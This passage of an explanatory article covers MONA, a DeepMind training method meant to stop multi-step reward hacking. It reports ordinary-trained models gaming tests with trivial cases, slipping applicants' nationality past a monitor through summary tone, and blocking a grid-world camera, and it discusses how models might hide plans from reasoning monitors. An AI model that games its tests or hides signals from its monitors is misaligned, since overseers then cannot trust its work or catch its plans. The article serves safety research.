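where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA maximises only

Rᵢ

The developers cut each run into single steps and train on each step as if it were a whole run. Success at the end of a run therefore doesn't reinforce the earlier steps that led to it, unlike in ordinary training.

Suppose a model can start a task honestly or take a first step that sets up a plot. The judge finds the honest step more useful, but the plot leads to a higher reward later. With γ at 1, the totals are:

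| First step | Approval | Later reward | Total in ordinary training | Total in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Plotting | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training reinforces the plot, while MONA reinforces the honest step. The judge doesn't have to recognise the plot, as long as it looks less useful than honest work. Merely lowering γ gives weaker protection. Here ordinary training reinforces the plot whenever γ is above 0.4, and if the plot's later reward were 10, it would do so even at a γ of 0.03. The size of the later reward makes no difference under MONA. But if the plot's first step looked better than the honest one, with an approval of 0.9, MONA would reinforce the plot.

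### Three experiments

Farquhar and his co-authors, all at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each setting, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. Over ten training runs, the MONA model's programs earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both models tried writing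 trivial tests during training, but only the ordinary one was later rewarded for it.

The second setting involved invented loan applications. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. By design, the applicant's cash flow pointed to the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

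0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

MONA reached roughly this score, and ordinary training exceeded it. The ordinary model had learned to describe the same facts more negatively for English applicants, who were marked for rejection in the data, than for Welsh ones. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality but found almost none in either model's summaries. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and MONA's did not.

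The third was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then earn reward for pushing both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data the MONA team released, that ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. MONA could also retrain an agent that started out hacking every time.

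The ordinary models in the two language experiments also received a reward for their first step, so feedback on each step doesn't prevent this kind of hacking if later rewards still count. The same problem could arise when a judge reads an agent's whole log of actions and gives it a single score.

### When results leak into the approval

The judge must not base approval on what happened after the step. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by passing each loan summary to a copy of the model that was no longer learning, letting the copy make the decision, and using the result as the approval. Hacking returned, because the model learned to slant its summaries in ways that swayed the copy.

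Safer kinds of approval restrict the model more. In the safest kind, a supervisor imagines finishing the task personally and approves only steps that would help, which limits the model to plans the supervisor could carry out. In the main experiments, the judge estimated how useful a step would be without seeing what came next. A supervisor could also ask a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Traders might then notice the slant in a loan summary and bet on a high score, and the supervisor would reward the slant without knowing about it.

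In the grid experiment, the approval came from a perfect policy, which real developers won't have. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers that learned to tell intended behaviour from hacking. The best run with this learned approval had no hacking, but the agent did what it was supposed to do only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that mostly fails at its task has little chance to hack it. We can therefore conclude very little from this result about whether learned approval is safe. Heath also ran most of the tests only once.

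### The cost in performance

MONA gives up some reward almost by definition, since it doesn't try to maximise the total. That was desirable in the loan experiment, but in other cases it would rule out strategies that are good for reasons the judge can't see. For example, a judge relying on foresight would have marked down a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players took for a blunder and later called brilliant.

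But a win in Go is exactly what the developers want, so they have no reason to ignore results there. MONA is easier to justify where results are a poor measure of what people want, as with vague tasks that take weeks.

Two theorems limit the loss. If the approval equals the reward an ideal agent would earn after the step, MONA finds the best possible strategy. If the approval equals the reward a human expert would earn after the step, MONA does at least as well as that expert. It can do better because it picks the best step at every point, while an expert with good estimates may still choose badly. Real approval is less accurate than either theorem requires, though MONA still worked in the grid experiments with fairly noisy estimates if the agent could look some way ahead.

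### Hours of thought inside one step

In MONA's language experiments, each step was a single response, and the model had no private reasoning. A current reasoning model may deliberate at length within a step, but the reward for the step depends on its product oᵢ and not on the deliberation cᵢ:

Rᵢ = R(sᵢ, oᵢ)

where sᵢ is the situation at the start of the step. For a task with only one step, this is the reward r(q, o) of output-level preference training. MONA therefore removes the incentive to plot from one step to the next, but has all the weaknesses of judging outputs within each step.

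The two-step example shows that the behavior MONA favors depends on where a step ends. If we merge the two steps and the judge rates only the final result, the plot scores 1.0 and honest work 0.5, so MONA now favors the plot, even though the model and the judge's preferences haven't changed.

Uesato and colleagues warned in 2020 that a single high-level action could set off a long sequence of smaller ones that includes tampering. They expected people to approve actions at this high level because nobody wants to rate every small movement of a robot. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be a command that starts a second agent or runs a long program.

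Developers can make the steps shorter, for example by ending one at every tool call. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping a step safely shorter than the model would need to do unacceptable harm. But some harm takes only one action, such as a bank transfer, and MONA doesn't block anything by itself.

Short steps also take a lot of time to approve. If a day's work involves 500 tool calls and a person spends two minutes on each, approving them takes nearly 17 hours. Other models would have to do most of the approving, and the agent could learn to exploit their mistakes one step at a time. A person who sees only a small piece of the work may also be unable to tell whether it is useful.

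### How far ahead to look

A relaxed version of MONA counts the rewards for the next M steps, and the judge's approval after that. A longer horizon (a larger M) usually makes the agent more capable but also gives it more opportunity to hack. In the grid, agents with noisy approval needed a longer horizon to get the box into the hole, but when the horizon was too long, they learned to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons.

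As a rough guide, suppose honest work requires looking m steps ahead, and the quickest hack pays off only when the agent looks k steps ahead. The horizon should then satisfy

m ≤ M < k

If good work needs a horizon of at least 5 steps and the quickest hack takes 12, any horizon from 5 to 11 will do. If the quickest hack takes only 4, no horizon gives both good work and protection. Better approval helps by shortening the horizon that good work needs, since the agent needs less foresight of its own. A more capable model may find a quicker hack, and developers who haven't seen the hack don't know how many steps it takes.

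A short-sighted agent can still stumble into a long hack if an early part of the hack happens to earn a good reward of its own. Farquhar's team consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for long hacks.

### Reading the reasoning within a step

Developers could combine MONA with a monitor that reads the reasoning inside each step. The judge would approve the action without seeing the reasoning, and the monitor would alert the developers to any sign of a plot. If those alerts lowered the judge's approval, the model would gain by hiding its plans, as in the experiments on penalising bad thoughts.

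The two methods help each other. If the model evenly divides an hour's worth of reading among 20 steps, the reasoning for each step takes about three minutes to read, and the reader knows which action it led to. MONA also removes one reason for the text to become misleading. In the loan experiment, the ordinary model put a hidden message in its summary because the message earned a reward in the next step. Under MONA, nothing rewards a step for sending such a message.

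The loan experiment also shows how easily a reader can miss a hidden signal. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still conveyed nationality through tone instead of mentioning it. The researchers think this happened because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

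Reading a model's reasoning can't help an overseer judge a step if the model doesn't write that reasoning down. If a model can reason as much without writing as GPT-6 Astra can, a step short enough for a person to judge comfortably may also be short enough for the model to plan silently. Shortening the steps gives the model less room to plot, but may also reduce the written evidence of a plot.

MONA gives a model no new reason to form a harmful aim that spans several steps, but it doesn't remove such an aim if the model acquired it elsewhere. Farquhar's team acknowledge that a model might pursue hacks that this training never encouraged.

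### Can a powerful system do without results?

Byrnes objected in 2023 that powerful systems need to learn from results. Much of what people know about inventing things or running companies comes from trying something and seeing what happens. If a model never learns this way, its judgement can improve only as far as its supervisor's approval can guide it.

One reply is that a model trained with MONA can still see results, even though they aren't part of its reward. It can run an experiment, read the outcome and choose its next step accordingly, and the supervisor can approve of that choice. But the experiment's success doesn't train the model to design better experiments. The supervisor could learn from the success and approve of better designs in future, though this would also give the model a slow way to influence its own approval through results.

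Developers could also reward results on short tasks that a program can check, and reserve approval for long tasks with vague goals. This would preserve much of what has made reasoning models capable, but a model could still exploit flawed tests and other loopholes in the short tasks, and what it learns from doing so can spread to the rest of its behaviour.

Byrnes's objection has less force for forecasts and policies whose effects take decades, because no method can learn from results that don't exist yet. Results do exist for most commercial work, and Ought concedes that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way displaced more structured ones. Ought hoped that people would switch to supervising the process for the most important uses once early advanced systems caused trouble,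 provided the methods were ready by then.

Farquhar and his co-authors don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still find and fix most reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm. They expect it to become necessary when developers can no longer rely on detecting the hacks. A company would then have to accept a noticeable loss in performance to prevent hacks it can't detect.
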